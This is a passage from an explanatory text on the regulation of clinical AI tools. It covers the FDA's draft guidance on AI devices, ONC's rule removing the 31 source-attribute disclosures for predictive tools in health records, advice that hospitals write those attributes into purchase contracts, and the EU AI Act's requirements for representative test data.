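The FDA has not yet settled what it expects. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its draft guidance from January 2025, recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups, and includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. The recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft is labeled "Not for Implementation". An earlier FDA list of planned guidance placed the final version in its second tier, but it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The new list's second tier includes final guidance on pulse oximeters, which more often read too high in people with darker skin.

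US rules on health records are moving towards less disclosure. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. These cover the tool's intended population, training data, validation and performance. In a February letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

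In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) issued a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that removes this requirement. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the old requirement applies until then.

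ONC's reasons for the removal, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them, were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments on this point opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. This seems the stronger argument for subgroup audits, because a purchasing committee can reject a tool based on a table of counts that would be of little use to a doctor treating one patient. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's device review.

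Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. Hospitals could add the counts, intervals and missing groups listed above to this list.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their test data must be sufficiently representative of the people they will be used on, and their instructions must describe performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act sets no minimum number of patients from each group. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that a political agreement had postponed these requirements while the EU completes the standards and guidance explaining them.
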